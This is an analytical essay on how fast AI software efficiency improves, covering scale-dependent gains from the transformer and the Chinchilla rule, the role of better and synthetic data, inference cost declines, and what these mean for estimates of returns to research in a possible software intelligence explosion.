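Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components mattered little. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. A better method of adjusting the parameters and a change in how the network rescales its internal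 numbers gave the largest gains, about 1.9-fold each. When the researchers put back four old components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute.

They also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. At this small scale, the modern transformer was only 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying that by published estimates for mixture of experts (2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) gives a total of about 60, which is less than 1/350 of 22,000.

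### A gain that grows with compute

They found the missing factor when they varied the size of the training runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold with about 10^15 operations of training compute and 26-fold with 3 × 10^16. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute multiplier rises with training compute. But the old and new versions of the transformer improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

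Gundlach and colleagues identify one other strongly scale-dependent change, the switch to the Chinchilla rule of scaling model size and data equally. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Following that advice wasted little compute at the scales where OpenAI had tested it, but the waste increased as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues derived the gain from switching mathematically, without an experiment.

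A simple example shows how one such discovery can look like years of invention. Suppose an old and a new method give the same score at some starting amount of compute, C₀, but each further doubling of compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one:

old method: points gained = 10 × log₂(C/C₀)

new method: points gained = 15 × log₂(C/C₀)

These are two straight lines when plotted against doublings of compute, and they start together and spread apart. A developer adopts the new method at the start and quadruples its compute every year, close to the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues use for frontier models.

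| Year | Compute used | Points gained | Compute the old method would need | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C₀ | 0 | C₀ | 1 |
| 1 | 4 C₀ | 30 | 8 C₀ | 2 |
| 2 | 16 C₀ | 60 | 64 C₀ | 4 |
| 3 | 64 C₀ | 90 | 512 C₀ | 8 |

Comparing each year's model with the old method makes software efficiency appear to double every year, although nobody has discovered anything since year 0. If research effort also doubled every year, dividing one growth rate by the other would give an r of 1, even though the later research achieved nothing. If the developer stops adding compute after year 3, the multiplier stays at 8.

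The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size. As training runs get larger, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to transformers without mixture of experts.

### Reconciling 22,000, 20,000 and 6,930

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute of frontier models in 2023 and 2025, which they took from Epoch AI's long-run trend. Their totals for the gain over an LSTM break down as follows.

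| Source of the gain | 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 operations) | 2025 (2 × 10^23 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725 | 846 |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | nearly 10 |
| Everything else they tested or took from the literature | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total (product of the rows, before rounding) | 6,930 | 21,400 |

Epoch AI's "over 20,000" is the 2025 total, rounded. Its closeness to Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is a coincidence, because their estimate stops in 2023. The fair comparison is between 22,000 and 6,930, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenization or many small innovations could account for it.

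They attribute 91% of the 2025 gain, measured in doublings, to the two scale-dependent changes. The 21,400-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, of which the transformer supplied 9.7 and the Chinchilla rule 3.3.

The table's two columns list the same inventions, but the total in one is three times as large as in the other, solely because its training runs are 15 times as large.

### What is left of the puzzle

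None of this explains much of the gap between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest item in the table, the transformer itself, doesn't apply. The remaining items multiply to a gain of only about 26-fold, even with the full tenfold gain from the Chinchilla rule.

The gain from mixture of experts may be more than twofold. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which it rises with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. Using 20 instead of 2 raises the total from 26 to about 260, which is still almost 4,000 times smaller than a million.

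So either tenfold a year is far too high for this period, or much of the progress came from things these experiments barely cover, such as better data and post-training. Epoch AI doubts that any single explanation accounts for the numbers. It also notes that AI became more capable in a recent year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent improvements can't easily explain.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

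The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, but the conclusions concern models trained with around 10^23. Extrapolating that far makes the result very sensitive to small errors in the slope. Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If that rate continued, the advantage at 10^23 operations would be about 14,000-fold. At a power of 0.3, it would be about 2,400-fold.

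The extrapolation may be too high. For the largest models of 2017, it gives the transformer a 91-fold advantage. Ho and colleagues estimated 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 operations.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. Older studies disagree about whether a network's design affects the slope. A translation study found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids, while a speech study found that transformers improved faster with scale.

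The evidence that scale-dependent gains exist is thus stronger than the evidence for their size. The fourfold rise between the two measured points requires no extrapolation, and separate evidence from much larger models supports the Chinchilla rule.

### What fixed compute would do to the returns

For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant question is how much progress researchers would have made without ever-larger training runs. Forethought looks at the gain with training compute held at 10^18 operations. From 2017 to 2025 it is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and the doubling time for training efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. (Gundlach and colleagues mention a gain of only 20-fold at this scale, but that is hard to square with the 26-fold gain they measured with a thirtieth of the compute.)

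If the same research effort produces half as many doublings, r is half as large. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7 if scale mattered as much in the subfields behind their average. Forethought's main estimate of r already includes a similar cut, to 9/16, based on image recognition, so it should not be halved again.

Even the 13-month figure may be too optimistic, since almost all the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer. One discovery in eight years is a poor basis for estimating a rate. A company with fixed hardware might go a long time without a comparable discovery, or automated researchers might make several quickly.

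Ho also sees a reason to revise r upward. Many estimates of r assume that training efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, the growth rate and r both roughly double, which would about cancel the halving. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at around 15%.

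Research still matters when its gains depend on scale. Researchers had to invent the transformer, and training larger LSTMs would never have produced its gains. Those gains arrived over many years as compute grew. A company that made such a discovery with fixed hardware would get the whole benefit for its current scale at once, which at today's scale could be a very large jump. It would then need another discovery to keep improving.

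Forethought thinks that scale-dependence could even raise the odds of an explosion. Different ideas may become worthwhile at each new level of compute, so if an explosion began with training runs of 10^32 operations, many methods that are useless at 10^27 might work. Large gains are also easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. On this view, slow progress at 10^18 operations is weak evidence about progress at a much higher fixed level of compute. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

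The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a cap of 10^24 operations, and notes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would match one 243 times larger today. If half of the efficiency doublings depended on growing compute, the factor would be about 16. The cap would then stay effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research itself.

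### Which other kinds of progress depend on scale

Of the three areas, inference efficiency probably depends least on larger training runs, because a company can quantize a model it already has or rewrite its kernels. If a lack of compute slows pretraining, research on cheaper inference could yield relatively higher returns, although nobody has measured how much higher.

It is less clear how much post-training gains depend on scale. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so the model must already be fairly capable. Ho thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on models as small as GPT-2. Forethought expects the gains from such training to depend on scale, but knows of no study that measures how its compute multiplier changes with scale. A clean experiment would be difficult because this training follows many choices about data and pretraining.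 If the amount of hardware were fixed, developers would keep the gains that current models have made possible, but methods that need a stronger pretrained model could be delayed.

### Google's explanation for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's recent statements show that these causes are hard to separate even inside a company. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. The model had scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index, which the company credited to more compute and greater organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

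A month later, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's new head attributed Gemini's recent recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. This is compatible with the earlier explanation if AI helped, but too little to show up as an overall acceleration.

Google's October explanation only loosely fits the view that scale drives progress. More compute can mean a larger pretraining run, more reinforcement learning or more experiments, and greater organizational investment presumably includes more research effort.

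## The view that better data accounts for much of the progress

Gundlach and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted text, which can miss how much better data improves performance on the tasks people care about. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data produced a large part of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms.

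Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. Millidge would divide that remainder into algorithms and data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on more data, including a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tests. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores.

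He admits that he offers little detailed evidence. He also expects algorithms to contribute more in future, as the easy gains from data run out. To test his view, he proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design with equal compute, each separately on 2022 data and on 2025 data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has an indirect argument for the same view. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect training data from a model's public outputs, but they can't see its developer's training tricks. If the tricks mattered most, he argues, catching up should be harder. However, competitors can also learn tricks by reading published research or hiring one another's staff.

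Ho agrees that better data is a major driver, and considers it the more likely explanation for the recent gains that came without much growth in training compute. But some studies that try to leave out synthetic data and models trained on other models' outputs still find very fast progress.

### Ways to improve a dataset

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the public web. Developers filter it by scoring each document, usually with a small classifier, and discarding the ones that look least useful. They deduplicate it by removing copies and near-copies, so that training doesn't waste compute on repeated text. They also choose the mix of web pages, code, mathematics and other sources.

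In rewriting, a language model turns an existing document into a clearer or more instructive form, such as a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. In fully synthetic generation, a model writes new material, such as a textbook chapter, from little more than a topic. If the model generating the text is stronger than the one being trained on it, this is also a form of distillation.

### From a better dataset to a compute multiplier

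To measure the gain from a new dataset, researchers train models at several scales on the old data and on the new data, keeping the rest of the method the same. For each dataset, they fit a curve of test score against training compute. They then pick a score and use the curves to find how much compute it takes to reach that score with each dataset. The ratio of the two amounts is the multiplier. Researchers can't just compare training losses, which measure the models' errors in predicting their own training text, because easier text gives a lower loss whether or not it teaches the model more.

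*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) was an early large effort to isolate the effect of data by fixing the training recipe and varying the dataset. A model trained on its best dataset performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. That figure reflects more than the difference in data, because Meta used its own recipe and trained its small model for much longer than makes the best use of training compute.

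A cleaner example comes from researchers at Apple. Their method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) starts from practice questions for ten common benchmarks. It ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by their similarity to those questions, trains a classifier to recognize the high-ranking ones, and keeps the top 10% of the whole collection, measured in tokens. The researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, with between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, and fitted curves to their scores. On average over the ten benchmarks, the selected data had a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered web text. Matching a run of 10^22 operations on unfiltered text would therefore take:

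10^22 / 4.7 ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 operations

The multiplier was 1.8 compared with Li and colleagues' filter on the same collection of web pages. Dividing 4.7 by 1.8 suggests that the older filter had made training about 2.6 times as efficient.

A small difference in scores can produce a large multiplier. In a bigger test with 6 × 10^22 operations, the selected data raised the average score from 63.3 to 66.5. If the multiplier was still 4.7 at that scale, a one-point error in the score would change the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6.

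### Why the same data can have many multipliers

The average of 4.7 hides large differences between benchmarks. The table uses a second collection of web text, where the average was also 4.7.

| Benchmark | Compute multiplier | Operations needed to match 10^22 on unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.4 | 9.6 × 10^20 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 9.5 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
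| MMLU (academic subjects) | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 2.8 | 3.6 × 10^21 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^21 |

The Apple researchers suggest that data selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is in particular documents. Models learn to handle pronouns from all kinds of text, so filtering helps less with that skill.

On 39 benchmarks that the researchers had not targeted, their model scored 44.2, while a model trained with the older filter scored 46.3. So although the new data had a multiplier of 1.8 over the older filter on the ten targeted benchmarks, its multiplier on the other 39 was less than 1. When the researchers targeted the 39 benchmarks instead, the resulting model scored 46.4 on those and still did slightly better on the original ten than the model trained with the older filter. Broad targeting seems to produce real improvement,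 but a multiplier from a few familiar tests may mostly measure preparation for those tests.

Contamination is a cruder version of the same problem, in which test questions slip into the training data and a model can score well from memory. In the Apple study, removing overlapping passages changed the average score by only 0.2 points. Rewritten data is harder to check because the usual method looks for matching strings of words, so it misses reworded questions.

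The best filter also changes with scale. At 10^20 operations, keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best, while at 10^23 the fitted curves favored keeping 30%. The researchers summarized the trend with a formula for the best percentage to keep, where C is training compute:

percentage kept = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, where this kind of filtering would gain nothing. The largest training runs are already bigger than that. The researchers caution that another formula may fit better near 100%, and the trend is much weaker when a developer trains a model of fixed size for longer, as companies often do. Still, a multiplier from small runs could overstate how much filtering helps the largest models.

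Strict filtering also reduces the supply of text. The top 10% of the second collection contains only 630 billion tokens, so a training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat it about 24 times. The Apple curves assume unlimited fresh data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law that covers both plentiful and scarce data, and distinguishes cases in which compute, data or model size is the main limit. When data is the limit, a filter that discards 90% of it may do more harm than good.

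### Data against model design from 2019 to 2025

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran something close to Millidge's proposed test. They took a publicly known model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the nonprofit Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger web collection with a much more sophisticated filter.

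Over six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient (1.51-fold a year), and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (1.24-fold a year). Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient (1.57-fold a year), well below the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the total.

The result supports Millidge on the relative importance of data, at least in small models. It does not explain the fast progress that most studies report, since threefold a year would compound to more than 700-fold over the same period. Patel and Han used mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and a different test could change the ranking of datasets. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material does little to help with these questions.

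Model design could matter more, relative to data, at larger scales. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design changes also keep large training runs stable or affordable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. On the other hand, Patel and Han's results could understate the gains from data, because they did not test synthetic data or material from paid experts, where companies have since put much of their effort. Most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl, and selection can improve a fixed collection only so far.

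### What synthetic data adds

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest measured gains in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text. Training on textbook-style material alone gave notably worse results than natural text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook-style material also did worse.

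The natural text in this comparison was unfiltered, which makes it easy to beat. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested rewriting methods against carefully filtered text. Of eight existing sets of rewriting instructions, only one clearly beat the best filtered dataset. Four new formats (mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers) also beat it, with average scores of 14.3 to 15.3 against 13.8. But the table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points and lowered it on a test of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from text that looks like the benchmarks.

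Rewriting poor web pages can also help when good ones are scarce. Models trained half on good pages and half on rewritten poor ones scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for models trained only on the good pages. Including original text still helped, though. Models trained on tutorials alone scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for models trained on an equal mix of tutorials and web text.

Both studies found that a bigger writer is usually no better. Kang and colleagues saw no reliable benefit above about 8 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues saw almost none above 1 billion. This keeps the cost low. At two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, a writer with 1.7 billion parameters and a new model with 100 billion need:

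2 × (1.7 × 10^9) = 3.4 × 10^9 operations to write a token

6 × 10^11 operations to train on it

Writing the data adds less than 1% to the compute used for training, not counting the compute for reading the source document. It would add about 23% if a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the data. Published multipliers often leave out the compute for writing the data and for training the model that writes it, so they overstate the saving when a developer needs a large new model to write the data.

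Companies already use the technique on a large scale. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). This shows that synthetic text can be produced at that scale, but not how much it contributed to the model's performance. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes the rewriting approach behind most of that text, reports large gains over other public synthetic datasets. It also warns that good synthetic data is hard to make, even harder to make work for larger models, and can be extremely expensive.

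One danger is model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from machine-written text that lacks the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rewritten web text, but the textbook mixtures did show the pattern predicted for model collapse. Automated researchers might train each generation of models on the previous one's writing. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results are little guide to what would happen after many.

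### Counting the people who make the data

Data work requires people other than researchers. Millidge estimates that the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI earned about the same amount in 2025, mostly from large AI companies. The suppliers use this money to pay doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write questions and demonstrate how to answer them. Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and cites a job listing for people to convert old documents into polished Word files.

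If we count only researchers when estimating r, we credit them with progress that came partly from these paid experts. Suppose efficiency triples every year while research staff grow 2.4-fold, the rate Tadepalli uses for frontier companies. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 1.3. Now suppose paid expertise makes up half of the effort and grows 3.5-fold a year, in the middle of a range Millidge thinks plausible. Total effort then grows by √(2.4 × 3.5), or about 2.9-fold a year, and r falls to about 1.0.

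Human experts matter even more once AI does the research, because their number can't double every few months. If they still supplied half of the effort, doubling the number of automated researchers would raise total effort only by a factor of √2, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. If they supplied a fifth, r would have to be above 1.25. Half may well be too high, since companies spend far more on compute than on data, and many gains in filtering came from research and experiments rather than from paid demonstrations. Nobody has published a breakdown that would settle the share.

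### Where automated researchers could take over

Patel and Han report Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many past data improvements by trial and error, training small models on different versions of a dataset and keeping the version that works best. A lack of human taste would matter little here, because Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of text quality were of limited value for choosing training data. Li and colleagues also found that small training runs were a useful guide to larger ones. Going by the Apple results, though, a company that used the best filter from its smallest runs in its largest would throw away too much text.

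Checks that take less compute can mislead. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 texts, Qwen3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases. SmolLM2's texts nevertheless made better training data, apparently because they were more varied. In a larger sample, more than three-quarters of Qwen3's texts began exactly the same way. An automated researcher that checked only whether the texts followed instructions would have chosen the model that produced the worse training data.

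It is unclear how far data can improve beyond the best human work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that past gains mostly brought training data closer to the standard of top experts, by filtering out poor text or paying people for better examples. Beyond that standard, AI has to create better examples than any it has seen. Forethought expects this to slow progress by a similar proportion at every later stage. Each step might take 50% longer, but if each was already taking less time than the one before, that would continue. This divides the speed in the law of motion by a constant and leaves r unchanged.

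That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If each further improvement in data became harder to make than it would have been with human examples, β would rise and r would fall. Forethought argues against a large effect because data in many areas has already come close to expert level, plausibly without a slowdown in software progress. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter is more pessimistic, arguing that by the time AI automates research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments and used up many of the easier gains.

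New discoveries would also make old data less useful. AI systems can work well with the transformer because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If automated researchers replaced it with a new architecture, they would have to produce similar material themselves or find ways to learn from much less. Forethought expects such problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

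Automated researchers can make their own data most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. Data on research taste is much harder to make. There are few records of how good researchers choose their experiments, and although AI could invent millions of examples, finding out which choices were good would require running the experiments.

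## Whether the kinds improve at measurably different rates

If research effort yields more in one kind of software progress than in another, that kind might also be improving faster. Published rates range from about 9% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of that spread exists because the studies measure different things, and the rates for training and inference are hard to distinguish.

### Training efficiency

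In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the rate that many forecasts use. They started from a standard formula in which a model's prediction errors shrink as it gets more parameters and training data. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of data more effective by a constant percentage every year, and fitted those percentages to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year, usually rounded to threefold. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, but the conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

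Their method treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill of MIT objects that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers do seem to differ widely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson find in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) that the compute needed for a given ability varies by up to 61-fold between developers. Improvements shared by all developers amounted to only 7.5-fold, or about three doublings, while the compute of frontier models doubled about 12 times.

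*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had already used a similar method for image recognition and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months. It also shows that tracking the compute needed to reach a single chosen score can mislead, because the choice of score can change the estimated rate of progress by a factor of about ten. If the score is easy, software seems to have contributed little, because early models could have reached it with slightly more compute. If it is very hard, almost all the progress is attributed to software, because early models might never have reached it.

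Newer studies combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assume:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. They estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by:

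e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. The first two generations give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, because its models gained less from extra compute and the method attributes the rest of the improvement to software. The calculation excludes distilled models and assumes the same gain at every scale of compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizons instead. In two families of open models, the horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.454. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, so effective compute must have grown at about 1.19/0.454, or 2.6 a year. Growth in physical compute accounts for about half of this. The rest, 1.27 a year or 3.5-fold, is the paper's estimate for software,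 which includes post-training.

Tadepalli uses this result to decide how much of the growth in time horizons would continue on fixed hardware. Training compute for frontier models grew 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 in logarithms, so software's share is:

1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) ≈ 0.46

The share could be from 0.31 to 0.71 because the software rate is uncertain. Using the older rate of 0.99 a year (the 8.4-month halving time) lowers the share to 0.40, and the *Rosetta Stone* index gives 0.52. None of these figures separates pretraining from post-training, so they cannot show which did more to lengthen the horizons.

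The fastest rates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, 2025) estimates this rate separately at different levels of ability. The median of these estimates is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Scher's overall expectation is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so the best models need not improve at this pace. One commenter on the post thought the estimate too high, but also thought threefold too low, because pretraining studies leave out post-training and distillation.

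Estimates of this type can rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally as a monthly rate, that fivefold gain would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

Later reviews have not narrowed the range. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI favored a yearly gain of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold.

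### Taking hardware and profit out of prices

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their models use on a task, so most studies of inference efficiency start from prices. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) tracked the price per token of models that matched a given score on one of six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For models that matched GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. The steepest falls were in the most recent year of data, so they may not last.

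The measured rate of price decline can depend heavily on which models are compared. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a million input tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall, or 3.9-fold a year. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also beats GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it came out in March 2023. Measured from GPT-4's release, the price of that level of performance fell 300-fold in under two years, or about 20-fold a year.

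Neither rate measures software improvement alone, because both also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. A price per token also doesn't show how many tokens a model needs, so a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of proprietary ones around May 2024. Among open models alone, price declines were smaller and more uniform.

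*The Price of Progress* deals with these problems in steps. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, which gives the cost of the whole test. It keeps only models that were not beaten on both price and score by an earlier one. It then fits:

ln(cost of the test) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, cost fell 5.3-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it fell 4.6-fold. Several companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price is more likely to be technical. The last step removes the fall in hardware costs, which the paper puts at 30% a year:

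4.60 × 0.7 ≈ 3.22

The same steps on the mathematics test AIME give a much faster fall at first (11.7-fold for all models and 4.7-fold for open ones) but almost the same final figure, 3.3-fold.

The hardware step may remove slightly too much. The 30% comes from *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. If performance per dollar rises by 30%, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by only 23%, and the remaining software gain is 4.60/1.3, or 3.5-fold.

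The choice of models matters more. The 3.2-fold rate comes from 35 price records. With all 72 records for open models, including those that were never good value, cost fell only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware would account for more than all of that fall, and the figure adjusted for hardware is 0.85, meaning that software made the models slightly more expensive to run. Restricting the data to good-value models is sensible because a company that wants many automated researchers would choose them, but the result describes the best options, not the typical model. The rate also depends on the models' scores, since before adjusting for hardware, cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

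As a check, *The Price of Progress* cites an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. If the gain took two years, it amounts to about 1.8-fold a year, well below 3.2.

Some of the remaining gain may also come from extra training compute. Tadepalli notes that developers can lower inference costs by training a smaller model for longer, and that a tenfold reduction takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company with fixed hardware could not keep lowering costs this way.

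The table shows how much less compute, or money, the same performance needed after a year.

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute to predict text equally well | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.4 (95%) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image recognition | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.9–37 (95%) |
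| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given score on a combined index | up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 (across Llama generations) |
| MIRI | Training compute to match an earlier model | up to 2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2–200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |
| Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI | Price per token for a given score | April 2023–March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | none (range across tasks) |
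| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models on GPQA Diamond, without hardware gains | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |

The adjusted inference rate is close to the lower estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that such figures agree closely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also describes the gains as similar, but notes that the inference record is shorter.

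### Dividing by the growth in research staff

Tadepalli turned his pooled rate of efficiency progress into returns by dividing it by the growth in research staff, 0.86 a year. Doing the same for each of the four estimates in the pool gives:

| Kind of progress | Growth a year (natural log) | r | r across the source's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, from open-model prices | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.50–2.22 (90%) |
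| Language pretraining | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.68–2.15 (95%) |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.39–2.42 (95%) |
| Pretraining gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | none reported |

The last row uses the 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that remains after removing the transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference estimate, which measures the kind of efficiency his model needs, and a sixth to each of the other three, which cover about a decade and measure compute directly:

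1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 ≈ 0.92

His efficiency returns would have been 1.24 instead of 1.07 if he had left out the scale-independent estimate and given a quarter of the weight to each of the two remaining training estimates.

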